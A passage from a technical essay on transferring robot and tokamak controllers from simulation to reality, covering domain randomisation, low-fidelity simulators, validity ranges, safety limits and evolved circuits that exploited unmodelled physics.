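The researchers gave the ratings themselves, and there were only five runs, so the individual failures are more informative than the averages. One controller that evolved without noise circled its arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this circuit and hit objects on the side where the controller used no sensors.

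Another controller evolved to drive towards a lamp in a simulator with doubled noise. It used two sensors that were both only just lit when the robot faced the lamp, so neither signal was normally strong enough to drive the robot forwards. In the simulator, the exaggerated noise occasionally made both signals strong enough. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed away from it.

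An optimiser can therefore exploit extra noise that is present in every trial, as it can any other simulator artefact. If the noise level had varied between trials, this controller would have done badly in the low-noise ones, and selection would probably have removed it.

### Domain randomisation and its price

Roboticists still apply Jakobi's rule through domain randomisation, which means varying a simulator's parameters between training runs so that a policy cannot rely on any one setting. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes how developers of two-legged robots use it. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new values for quantities such as the robot's masses, joint friction, motor strength and delays. If the ranges are wide enough to include the real robot, the policy should work on it without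 further training. Ranges that are too wide can make the policy over-cautious or unstable, and Bao and colleagues say that developers still choose the ranges largely by rule of thumb.

A policy trained on a range of floor friction is cautious because it must avoid slipping on the most slippery floor in that range. Suppose a robot runs around a bend with a radius $r$ of 1 m. It slips if its speed exceeds $\sqrt{\mu g r}$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the floor, which the robot cannot sense, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. On a floor with $\mu = 0.8$, it could run at 2.8 m/s. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws $\mu$ from between 0.5 and 1.25 to train the four-legged robot ANYmal. With that range, a policy that never slips in training has to stay below 2.2 m/s. If the builder extends the range down to 0.2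 to cover wet tiles, the limit falls to 1.4 m/s, half of what the floor with $\mu = 0.8$ allows.

Training will not necessarily produce the cautious speed, because it maximises the average reward. Suppose the reward is the robot's speed if it stays upright and zero if it falls. With the original range, the best speed is 2.2 m/s, and the robot never falls. With the wider range, the best speed is 2.0 m/s, and the robot falls on about a fifth of the sampled floors. Adding slippery floors has made the robot slower, but it won't learn to avoid falling on them unless the builder also penalises falls heavily enough in the reward.

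A policy with memory can avoid some of this trade-off. Bao and colleagues describe policies that infer the current conditions from recent readings and actions. A robot with such a policy could detect a slippery floor in its first few steps and slow down only there, provided those first steps are slow enough that it doesn't fall.

Some developers don't randomise the dynamics at all. *Sim2Real Transfer for Reinforcement Learning without Dynamics Randomization* (2020) reports a successful transfer without it, and that omitting it speeds up training and can improve performance. The paper leaves industrial contact tasks to future work because common simulators model friction, soft objects and snap-fit parts poorly or not at all.

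### A walking robot trained without legs

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known case for less detail. The researchers trained robots to reach a given point in a building the robots had never seen. They simulated three four-legged robots (Unitree's A1 and AlienGo, and Boston Dynamics' Spot) in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. Each policy received depth images and the direction and distance to its goal, and once a second it commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds.

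The simple version of each simulator calculated where the commanded speed would take the robot in one second and put it there without simulating walking. If that would cause a collision, the robot stayed where it was. In the detailed version, a leg controller turned the command into joint torques, and a physics engine calculated the contact between feet and floor 240 times a second.

Policies trained in the simple version did better than those trained in the detailed one, even when Truong and colleagues tested both in the detailed version. With the A1 in iGibson's detailed version, for example, the policy trained without legs reached its goal in 62.1% of episodes, compared with 24.2% for the policy trained with them. Policies trained in the detailed version also transferred poorly between simulators, although both used the same physics engine.

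The researchers then tested policies on a real Spot in an office lobby, over five routes with three separately trained copies of each policy. They counted how often the robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle.

| Where the policy trained | Success in simulation | Success on the real Spot | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, detailed | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
| iGibson, detailed | 20% | 67% | 12.9 |
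| Habitat, simple | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |

Simulation overestimated one of the detailed policies, underestimated the other, and ranked them in the wrong order. With 15 real runs per policy, the difference between 40% and 67% could be chance, but the simple simulator's advantage over the detailed version of Habitat is too large to be chance.

The experiment does not show that accurate leg physics would be harmful. The simple simulation ran much faster, and in one comparison it gave the policy about 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one gave 50 million in seven days. The extra practice may explain much of the difference. The detailed simulation also used a different leg controller from Spot's own, which Boston Dynamics does not publish, so the extra detail did not match the real robot. Truong and colleagues found that policies trained in the detailed simulation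 gave slow commands and often got stuck near obstacles. They attribute this partly to the simulated legs, which could become unstable at speeds the real legs handled well.

"Lower fidelity" here refers only to how the legs were simulated. Both versions used more than 1,000 detailed scans of real interiors, so the policies trained with realistic rooms and furniture. On the real robot, Boston Dynamics' software kept Spot balanced and moved its legs. The software's collision avoidance also stayed on, set to intervene at 10 cm, so the 100% success rate measures the policy and this software together.

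Adding a little measured detail improved the simple simulator. Truong and colleagues commanded the real Spot to move at random speeds, recorded 6,000 differences between the commanded and actual speeds, and added errors of the same size during training. Success on the real robot stayed at 100%, and a score that also rewards short paths rose from about 83% to 88% or 89%. The few numbers that describe the spread of these errors are effective parameters for the legs.

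Teleporting the robot works less well if it has to move quickly. Bono (2024), in *Learning to Navigate Efficiently and Precisely in Real Environments*, argues that an efficient robot keeps moving while its policy works out the next command, so the policy has to anticipate where the robot will be when the command takes effect. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and makes three decisions a second travels 33 cm between decisions. Bono's simulator includes a model of how the robot and its built-in controller accelerate, updated 30 times a second. This is far simpler than simulating every joint, but it restores the part of the motion that the policy's timing depends on.

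### Pictures and physics on a tabletop

A study of robot arms seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation and ran more than 10,000 trials on real arms. Their policy is a large neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs target joint angles. It learned each of five tasks by copying 100 simulated demonstrations.

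Jin and colleagues compared three levels of rendering, which generates the camera images. They also distorted the physics in another version, cutting the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 0.001 and gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s², and making objects bouncier. Each row below gives real success rates from 1,560 trials.

| Training simulator | Ring bell | Place cup | Hammer block | Stack bowls | Pick up bottles | All trials |
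|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rendering, normal physics | 50% | 41% | 12% | 63% | 24% | 38% |
| Medium rendering | 46% | 23% | 8% | 55% | 19% | 29% |
| Low rendering | 13% | 15% | 0% | 42% | 6% | 15% |
| Distorted physics | 40% | 36% | 3% | 59% | 12% | 31% |

Poor rendering cut the overall success rate by more than half, and absurd physics cut it by about a fifth. Jin and colleagues conclude that realistic images and realistic physics both help, that images help more, and that improving rendering beyond the medium level adds little. The last conclusion does not fit every task, since the best rendering nearly doubled success with the cup.

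The distorted physics also affected gripping less than the parameter values suggest. To hold an object still, a gripper has to squeeze with a force proportional to gravity divided by friction. Jin and colleagues reduced both, so the required force rose only about two and a half times. Sliding changed far more. An object that a gripper nudges to 1 cm/s normally stops within a hundredth of a millimetre, but with the distorted values it slides for a metre. These changes affected tasks differently. Success at stacking bowls hardly fell, while success at picking up two bottles halved and success with the hammer fell by three quarters. An average over the five tasks therefore hides how much physics matters to the tasks that depend on contact. The study also cannot show that images matter more than physics in general, because there is no common scale for comparing the severity of low-quality rendering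 and distorted physics.

Copying demonstrations may have made the policies less sensitive to inaccurate physics. A policy trained to maximize reward could have learned to slide the cup across a frictionless table, but imitation doesn't train a policy to do this unless the demonstrations include it.

The same study tested domain randomisation one factor at a time. On the bell task, a policy trained without variation succeeded in 2.7% of real trials. Varying the lighting raised this to 12.3%, varying the table's height by up to 3 cm raised it to 36.9%, and varying five factors together raised it to 49.7%. The table's height affects both what the camera sees and how far the arm has to reach, so the policy has to learn how the two are connected. These policies showed no sign of the caution that variation can cause in walking robots.

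Changing the background at every simulation step worked better than changing it once per episode, and for the cup task it raised real success from 10.2% to 23.1%. This looks inconsistent with Jakobi's warning against noise that is present in every trial, but he was evolving controllers for reward. A policy that learns by imitation has nothing useful to exploit in the changing background, which mostly prevents it from associating an action with a particular background.

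When Jin and colleagues did train for reward, performance improved in simulation and on the real arms, but the gap between the two scores also widened. A policy that only copied demonstrations averaged 18% in simulated tests under unfamiliar conditions and 6% on the real arms. After reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator, it averaged 53% and 33%, and after reinforcement learning with randomisation, 71% and 43%, a gap of 28 percentage points.

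### One missing effect in the joints

For legged robots, omitting a single effect from the simulation can decide whether a policy trained there works on the real robot. An early example is ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose motors drive its joints through springs. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) observed that ordinary rigid-body physics describes its limbs well, but that it was hard to model what happens between a command and the resulting torque, including software delays, the motor's internal controller and the give in the joint. They judged this nearly impossible to model accurately from first principles, and found an existing hand-built model too inaccurate for training a high-performance controller.

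The researchers recorded commands and torques on the real robot, trained a neural network to predict the torques from the commands, and put it inside an otherwise conventional simulator. The simulator still ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and no policy took more than 11 hours to train on one desktop computer. On the real robot, the learned policy followed random speed commands with an average error of 0.143 m/s, compared with 0.231 m/s for the best earlier controller. It also beat ANYmal's speed record by 25%. *Learning to Walk in Minutes* later kept a learned motor model for ANYmal and randomised the friction of the ground, which shows how developers can combine the two approaches by measuring an effect that depends on the robot and varying one that depends on its surroundings.

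A learned motor model can fail in conditions its training data doesn't cover. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) first trained a six-legged Lenovo robot with the usual randomisation of motor properties. The real robot could walk backwards but fell when it walked forwards. They recorded its backward walking, trained a motor network on those recordings and used the network to train a new policy. With this policy, the robot walked steadily on flat ground but failed on stairs, possibly because the recordings contained no stairs.

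Measurements then showed unusually high friction in the joints relative to their torque. The robot weighs 32 kg, but its joints are about as strong as those of a common 12 kg robot, so it has little torque to spare. The first simulator had included viscous friction, which grows with speed and disappears when the joint stops. It had left out static friction, the resistance that a motor has to overcome before a stationary joint moves at all. If a controller pushes with a torque of $K_P$ times the error in angle, a joint with static friction $\tau_s$ can stop anywhere within

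$$|e| \le \frac{\tau_s}{K_P}$$

of its target. With $\tau_s = 2$ N·m and $K_P = 25$ N·m/rad, the error can reach 0.08 rad, which puts the foot of a 30 cm leg as much as 2.4 cm out of place. No value of viscous friction reproduces this, so no amount of randomising it could have prepared the policy.

Adding static friction to the randomised quantities gave the best overall results of the three methods. It also made training harder, so Hu and colleagues had to simplify the learning task. They had to diagnose the physical problem before randomisation could help.

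When a simulator already models the relevant effects but their values are unknown, developers can fit its parameters to measurements of the real system, which is called system identification. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes doing this for parameters that are hard to measure on the Spot robot. A search program adjusts the parameters to bring the distribution of data from the simulator closer to the distribution from the real robot. Comparing distributions avoids having to match a simulated run to a real one moment by moment, which is difficult once small differences make the feet land at different times.

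The resulting policies ran at more than 5.2 m/s, over three times the top speed of Spot's standard controller, with a phase in which all four feet leave the ground. The comparison is between different controllers, so it does not isolate what the fitting contributed. Running this way is far from the conditions in which Truong and colleagues could ignore Spot's legs, when the robot moved at no more than 0.5 m/s.

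### Learning in one simulator and refining in another

Apptronik, which makes the humanoid robot Apollo, has proposed using a simple simulator and a detailed one in turn. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that an accurate simulator can prevent a large robot from learning.

Their argument rests on how motors scale. At the start of training, a policy tries random target positions for the joints, and a controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring. The stiffness $K_P$ that a heavy limb needs is proportional to its inertia times the square of its natural frequency. For a limb of mass $m$ and length $L$, the inertia grows as $mL^2$ and the squared frequency falls as $1/L$. If a designer enlarges every dimension of a robot by a factor $c$, its mass grows as $c^3$, so

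$$K_P \propto mL \propto c^4, \qquad \tau_{\max} \propto c^3$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is the largest torque the motors can supply. A robot twice as large therefore needs springs 16 times as stiff but has only eight times the torque. A random target that used half the torque of the small robot uses all of the large one's. The large robot's motors spend much of early training at their limits, and the policy learns slowly. Lower stiffness would make learning easier, but the policy would then transfer badly.

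Morgenstein and colleagues first train a policy for the robot Apollo in a simulator with low stiffness and without joint friction, delays or limits on torque and speed. Alongside it, they train a second network to predict the robot's next posture and which feet will be on the ground. They then move to a detailed simulator that they have checked against the real robot and that uses the same stiffness. There they train a new policy, rewarding it for reproducing the predicted postures. The new policy can use quite different commands to do so, because the two stages share only the geometry of the motion. It then runs on Apollo without further training.

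Morgenstein and colleagues also want to avoid being tied to one simulator. Checking a simulator against a robot takes so much work that a company can rarely do it twice, so its research then depends on what that simulator can do. Their method requires checking only the second simulator.

Their paper gives no success rates for the real robot and no comparison with a policy trained only in the detailed simulator, so the benefit remains unproven. The drone team described earlier rejected using two simulators, but the projects it criticised used the second only to validate the policy, whereas Apptronik trains again in it. The method still depends on the second simulator including every limit that matters. If neither simulator models heat and the first stage teaches a stride that would overheat the knees, the new policy will learn the same stride.

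### What the policy sees, commands and leaves to others

Much of the disagreement disappears when one looks at the policy's place in the robot's control system.

| Study | The policy observes | It commands | What corrects errors below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakobi, T-maze | Distances to nearby walls, and light | Wheel speeds | A precise controller on each wheel |
| Truong and colleagues | Depth images, and the goal's direction and distance | The body's speed, once a second | Spot's own balance, leg control and collision avoidance |
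| Jin and colleagues | A colour image and an instruction | Joint angles | Joint controllers, but nothing for an object that slips |
| Hwangbo and colleagues, Hu and colleagues | The recent motion of the body and joints | Joint angles | Joint controllers, but nothing for lost balance |

A policy's observations determine which parts of the scene need detail. A policy that sees only depth cannot react to the colour of the light, so a builder can leave colour out. Jin and colleagues' policy works from a colour image, and poor rendering more than halved its success. Truong and colleagues' policies needed accurate room shapes, which both versions of the simulator supplied. Both studies found that realistic surroundings could be combined with poor physics, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest.

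The commands determine which mechanics need detail. Suppose an omitted source of drag would slow a robot by 0.1 m/s if nothing corrected it. A controller that measures the speed and pushes back with a feedback gain of $K$ reduces the error to

$$\frac{0.1}{1+K}\ \text{m/s}$$

With a gain of 9, the error is 0.01 m/s, or 1 cm over a one-second command. The navigation policy then receives the robot's new position and corrects for the centimetre. When a policy commands joint angles instead, the joint controllers correct the angles, but the policy itself has to keep the robot upright if a leg arrives late or stops 2 cm from its target. That is why motor delays and static friction determined the outcome for ANYmal and the Lenovo robot, while a simulation of Spot could omit them.

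The controller also needs time and spare force to correct an error. If the motors are already at their limit, it cannot push harder, and the full error returns. If a foot slips, the robot can fall before a policy that acts once a second acts again.

Leaving a lower-level controller out of training assumes that the controller will work, and a safety test must also check that assumption. Truong and colleagues' simple simulator was better for learning a route through an office, but it would record no falls on an icy ramp because its simulated robot has no feet that could slip.

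## Keeping the agent where the simulator is valid

A builder who cannot add missing physics to a simulator may be able to keep the agent out of situations where that physics matters. A simulator's validity range is the set of states and motions over which engineers have checked it against measurements. If the agent can act only within that range, the simulator's errors elsewhere matter much less. The office experiments with Spot benefited from this, though not by design, because the robot never moved fast enough for its legs to matter. Researchers at ETH Zurich applied the idea deliberately to a soft robotic fish.

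### A simulated fish without a wake

In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) built a robotic fish with a rigid head and a flexible plastic tail. A single motor bends the tail by pulling on two tendons. The fish had to swim to a marker in an outdoor pool, using positions from an overhead camera.

A real fish's thrust depends on the vortices its tail sheds. Calculating these vortices is too slow for the millions of steps that training needs, so the team used a simple fluid model in the simulator MuJoCo. The model calculates the force on each part of the body from that part's speed at that instant. It ignores the effect of earlier strokes on the water, so the simulated fish leaves no wake.

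As a result, the simulator cannot distinguish between two very different ways of swimming. If the tail swings with amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$, its peak speed is $v = 2\pi f A$, and the model makes thrust proportional to $v^2$. Compare a wide stroke of 6 cm once a second with a flutter of 6 mm ten times a second:

$$2\pi \times 1 \times 0.06 \;=\; 2\pi \times 10 \times 0.006 \;\approx\; 0.38\ \text{m/s}$$

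Both produce the same thrust in the simulator, but they create different vortices in real water, so there is no reason to expect them to propel the fish equally well.

The team had fitted the model's 15 coefficients to recordings of the real fish beating its tail at 1 to 4 Hz. Some of the fin's coefficients came out far larger than the head's because they are effective parameters that also account for thrust from vortices, which the model leaves out. Nobody had checked whether the coefficients could still account for that thrust at 10 Hz.

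When a policy for a simulated fish could command the motor's angle directly, it learned to flutter the tail. Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the policy reduced the amplitude and raised the frequency until the tail moved just as fast. A filter that smoothed the commands worked better, but much of the rapid motion returned whenever the fish swam in reverse.

### A ceiling on the tail beat

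The team's solution was a motion generator between the policy and the motor. The policy chooses six numbers, and the generator turns them into a rhythmic target for the motor's angle:

$$\theta_m = \theta_c + (a_1\cos\phi + b_1\sin\phi) + (a_2\cos 2\phi + b_2\sin 2\phi)$$

The angle $\theta_c$ sets the centre of the stroke, which lets the fish turn, and the four coefficients $a_1$, $b_1$, $a_2$ and $b_2$ set the stroke's size and shape. The sixth number is the frequency at which the phase $\phi$ advances, and in training it could not exceed 4 Hz. At 4 Hz, a tail speed of 0.38 m/s requires an amplitude of 1.5 cm, so a 6 mm flutter can't reach that speed.

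Even with the ceiling, a beat faster than 2 Hz can include some motion above 4 Hz, because the terms in $2\phi$ oscillate at twice the chosen frequency. Maloney and colleagues therefore measured how the power in the tail's velocity was spread across frequencies. They used velocity because a flutter barely changes the tail's angle but can move the tail as fast as a wide stroke does.

| Motion | Share of tail-velocity power below 4 Hz |
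|---|---|
| Real fish, in the runs used to fit the fluid model | 92% |
| Policy with the motion generator, in simulation | 97% |
| Unconstrained policy, in simulation | 44% |
| Policy with the motion generator, on the real fish | 62% |

More than half of the unconstrained policy's motion was at frequencies where nobody had compared the simulated water with real water. The policy might still have worked on the real fish, but its simulated score gives little evidence either way.

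The 62% figure is partly due to a mistake. On the real fish, the team had set the ceiling to 6 Hz instead of 4, which made every commanded frequency 1.5 times too high. Correcting for this raises the share to 77%. Irregular sampling of the motor's angle also adds some spurious fast motion, but Maloney and colleagues could not fully explain the remaining difference.

The policy ran on the fish without further training. When the team left the fish alone, it came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 targets and within 20 cm of 13. When they disturbed it, it came within 5 cm of 5 of 8 targets and within 20 cm of 7. The team placed the targets by hand, so these fractions do not estimate how often the fish would reach a randomly chosen point.

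Maloney and colleagues never ran the unconstrained policy on the fish, so we don't know whether it would have failed there. Their comparison in simulation was also uncontrolled, because the policies had trained with different fluid fits and motor models. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can transfer from a simulator that doesn't model the wake, but weaker evidence that the frequency ceiling made this possible.

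### Errors inside the range

The simulated motor was also badly wrong. It followed commands almost perfectly in training, but the team measured the real motor only after the pool tests. The real motor lagged its commands by about 14 milliseconds and, for a given error in angle, pushed back about 1/150 as strongly as the simulated one.

The slow strokes probably made the 14-millisecond lag less harmful. In the pool, the tail beat about 1.3 times a second, so the lag was less than 2% of a cycle. At 10 beats a second, it would have been 14%. A limit chosen because of one omission from the simulator can also reduce the effect of another that nobody has noticed.

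The frequency ceiling cannot correct a model that is wrong at ordinary frequencies. With some early combinations of body mass and fluid coefficients, the simulated fish swam backwards when its tail should have driven it forwards. The team fixed this by taking the masses from the design files instead of letting the fluid fit compensate for errors in them. A fit that weighted all parts of each run equally also made the fish move backwards for its first few strokes. The team prevented this by giving errors at the start four times the weight of those at the end. The ceiling would not have caught either fault, so the builder has to compare the simulator with measurements throughout the permitted range, including how the agent starts moving.

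### Training a controller to avoid poorly modelled plasma

A builder can train the policy to stay within the range where the simulator is valid, instead of restricting the available actions. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center did this on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma away from its walls. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained a neural network to set the voltages of TCV's 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

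Their simulator balanced the magnetic force on the plasma against its pressure, but it did not calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma. It described the pressure and current with simple curves, whose settings varied between training runs. The team knew the simulator represented some conditions poorly, so when a simulated plasma approached those conditions, they lowered the reward or ended the run with a large penalty. They called this "learned-region avoidance".

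The team used the same method for a hardware fault. TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero output when a coil's current changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage. The team penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage whenever it reversed a current.

The trained network worked on the real machine without further adjustment. In a test that changed the plasma's current, position and shape, the plasma's outline was off by an average of 0.75 cm, within the team's 2 cm target. Another network held two plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

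A penalty only discourages the policy from leaving the range. Suppose a manoeuvre adds 2 points to the score of every run but takes the plasma out of range in 1% of them, with a penalty of 100 points each time. The expected penalty is 1 point per run, so training favours the manoeuvre. A penalty above 200 points would reverse this, but only if the simulator's 1% figure is accurate. If the true figure is 5% and the simulator's is 0.1%, the policy will keep using the manoeuvre.

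Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, the sudden losses of control that can damage a tokamak. They advise operators of machines that cannot tolerate disruptions to install a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

### Later tokamak controllers

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepMind's follow-up work on TCV, which improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape in simulation by up to 65%. The earlier controllers tended to settle slightly away from the target current. A network with memory might have corrected this, but the team thought it more likely to overfit to the simulator, so they kept the existing kind of network and gave it the average error so far as an extra input.

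By October 2026, researchers had also demonstrated learned magnetic control on DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, 2026). *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports that the EXL-50U team likewise corrected for accumulated error to compensate for differences between its model and the machine.

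A controller can become less accurate outside the conditions it trained on, as experiments on the DIII-D tokamak showed. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) first trained controllers on simulated plasmas without external heating. On the real machine, errors in the plasma's shape stayed below 2 cm at low pressure but grew as external heating raised the pressure. They trained a second set of controllers on measured temperature and density profiles, scaled over a wide range, and the errors of this set did not grow with pressure in the conditions tested.

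Subbotin and colleagues suggest that future power plants define "normal operation" strictly and treat anything outside it as a failure that triggers machine protection. The limit of the simulator's valid range then becomes part of the plant's safety system, so operators need sensors that detect when the plasma crosses it.

Adishchev and colleagues combined both kinds of limit in a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. Their controller can change each coil's current only as fast as the power supply allows, because that limit is built into the action. Exceeding any of the other limits ends the training run. They tested the controller on 1,024 combinations of targets. It formed the required magnetic shape in 86% of them and kept it until the end of the run in 58%. Failures were concentrated at high plasma currents, where it formed the shape in only 59% of cases.

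A map like this shows operators which targets the controller handles badly, but it cannot show where the simulator is wrong, because it comes from the simulator used in training. In the three runs that Adishchev and colleagues describe in detail, the simulated plasmas may have left the simulator's validity range without breaking any limit. One limit applies to the safety factor, which measures how tightly the magnetic field lines twist, with lower values meaning a tighter twist. At the plasma's edge it stayed above 5, far from the limit of 2, but at the centre, where the listed limits did not apply, it fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. Real plasmas usually undergo repeated internal collapses when the central value is below 1.

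### Lost ability

The fish missed all four targets between 90 and 120 degrees to one side and succeeded in only one of ten attempts to follow a figure of eight. Maloney and colleagues attribute these failures to the motion generator's wide turns. The frequency ceiling may not be the cause, though, because the real fish's setting for turns was also 5.3 times smaller than the one used in training. A correctly configured generator might recover much of the lost agility.

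In another DIII-D project, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*) fitted 25 neural-network models to about 18,000 past experiments and used them to train policies that control how fast different parts of the plasma rotate. They also found that methods with conservative penalties, including penalties for disagreement between models, tended to make policies too cautious. The best policy was trained without an explicit penalty and had a tracking error of 29.5. Among the penalised methods, MOPO had an error of 84.6, but MOBILE came close to the best with 33.0.

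These scores cannot show whether the bolder policy was better, because the team calculated them with the same learned models used to train it. Only the winning policy ran on the tokamak, where it responded sensibly when the targets changed but consistently missed them. Sonker and colleagues attribute much of the difference from simulation to noisier real-time measurements, and heating equipment also malfunctioned during the session.

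### Limits that have to hold after training

Rewards and ending episodes early influence a policy only during training. As Tracey and colleagues note, the reward is not calculated during deployment. A policy that learned to avoid some conditions will probably keep avoiding them in familiar situations, but nothing stops it from entering them in a new situation.

A motion generator still restricts the policy after training, provided its settings are right. The fish swam with a frequency limit of 6 Hz, although the team had checked only up to 4 Hz, and the policy worked well enough that the error was not obvious. Software that compared the limit with the checked range at start-up would have caught the error.

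On DIII-D, engineers enforce some limits separately from the learned controllers. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes PACMAN, a framework that runs several such controllers. Its last step holds every command between a fixed minimum and maximum. If an essential sensor fails, the controller that depends on it sends no command, and if two controllers issue conflicting commands for the same equipment, PACMAN sends neither. Rothstein and colleagues warn that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest a planned shutdown of the plasma as a future default.

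Separate limits on each quantity can permit combinations that nobody has tested. Suppose a team tests a robotic fish with tail strokes of 6 cm at 1 Hz and 1.5 cm at 4 Hz, then limits amplitude to 6 cm and frequency to 4 Hz. A stroke of 6 cm at 4 Hz satisfies both limits, but the tail moves at 1.5 m/s, four times as fast as in either test. The team would need a third limit, on the product of amplitude and frequency.

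The simulator should include the same limits during training. Otherwise a policy may learn to depend on a strong correction that the real machine's software will cut short.

### Disturbances

An agent can leave the validity range even if every command it sends is within the limits. Suppose engineers have checked a drone simulator at airspeeds up to 10 m/s. Limiting the drone's speed over the ground to 10 m/s is enough in still air, but a 5 m/s headwind raises its airspeed to 15 m/s. To stay in range, the drone must then fly no faster than 5 m/s over the ground. In a wind above 10 m/s, it is out of range even when it hovers.

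More generally, let $S$ be the set of states within the range and $W$ the set of disturbances the agent may meet. Limits on its actions can keep it in range only if

$$\text{for every } s \in S \text{ there is a permitted action } a \text{ such that } s' \in S \text{ for every } w \in W$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Engineers can use the simulator to check this, as long as it has been validated for the disturbances in $W$ as well. But they have to find out from the world how strong the disturbances get, and the policy must actually choose the action that keeps it in range.

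The robotic fish coped well with mild disturbances, although its training had included none. It came within 20 cm of the target both times the team prodded it with a stick, on all three swims through stirred water, and in two of three runs that began with the fish moving backwards or spinning. Its policy steers by the target's current distance and direction, so it could correct its course after a disturbance.

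Once a disturbance has pushed the agent out of range, the limits can make recovery harder. A drone in a 12 m/s wind beside a building may need full thrust to avoid hitting it, and a limit chosen for calm weather would prevent that. Engineers therefore need a fallback controller that can exceed the normal limits, tested in physical experiments or in a simulator valid for those conditions. The fallback must also act in time. PACMAN works in milliseconds, and Rothstein and colleagues consider it unsuitable for sudden vertical movements of the plasma, which can end in a disruption in less than a millisecond.

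## When omitted physics becomes exploitable in the world

Engineers could cap the robotic fish's tail beat because they knew their simulator left out the wake. They cannot limit a physical effect that nobody has thought of, and sometimes an agent can use that effect. The agent can then act in the real world in ways it could not in the simulator, which is the reverse of the earlier cases in which agents exploited the physics engine.

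Suppose a tester wants to know whether one program can alter another program's data. In a simulated computer whose memory stores every bit perfectly, no program can do this. On many real computers a program can, because using one part of a memory chip disturbs the electric charge in the part next to it. The simulator's result is therefore wrong for those computers, and more testing in the same simulator will not correct it, because the simulator leaves out the disturbance.

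### A circuit that used more than its wiring

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known case, an electronic circuit that Thompson evolved rather than designed. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. Each of the chip's cells computes a simple logical function of its inputs and can pass signals to its four neighbours. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner, and a string of 1,800 bits set their functions and connections.

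The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. Many people thought the task was impossible. A cell responds in a few nanoseconds, and each cycle of the waves lasts around 100,000 times as long.

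A genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 configurations. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then mutated and recombined copies of the better configurations to produce the next generation. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 2,800, it separated the tones, apart from some rapid glitches. The last of these disappeared around generation 4,100, after about 200,000 trials on the chip.

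Thompson then worked out which cells the final circuit needed. He traced every path of wires and cells that could lead to the output, which left only about half of the circuit. Then a program froze cells at constant values and kept each freeze if the circuit still worked as well as before. This reduced the circuit to 32 cells, including some with no path to the output. Freezing one of these degraded the circuit severely, although no other cell received the result it computed. Freezing certain others did too little harm for the measurements to detect, but the loss became obvious once the program had frozen several.

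A digital model of the chip assumes that every cell outputs either 0 or 1 and that cells affect one another only through the connections in the circuit diagram. Both assumptions failed. A logic gate is a group of transistors with such high gain that its output normally swings to one extreme or the other. Designers avoid arrangements in which it might not, and they usually add a clock so that each signal has time to settle before anything uses it. The genetic algorithm had no such constraints, and it connected the cells in feedback loops whose voltages varied continuously. Partway through the run, the waveforms looked "utterly absurd to a digital designer", in Thompson's words. The unconnected cells probably affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, though Thompson did not establish which.

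The digital model is accurate for the circuits people normally build because their designers follow the rules that keep it accurate. Even within that model, fast gates can measure long times. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a circuit that Thompson evolved in a simulation of 100 gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. It produced a 4 kHz wave by combining two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency. For the tone circuit, however, a digital simulator would wrongly show that the unconnected cells cannot affect the output, and an engineer who removed them on that basis would break the circuit.

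### An accidental radio

A few years later, Paul Layzell tried to evolve a 25,000-cycle-per-second oscillator from ten transistors, without capacitors to set the timing. Ten of his 20 runs succeeded. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) explains that some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily because they were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

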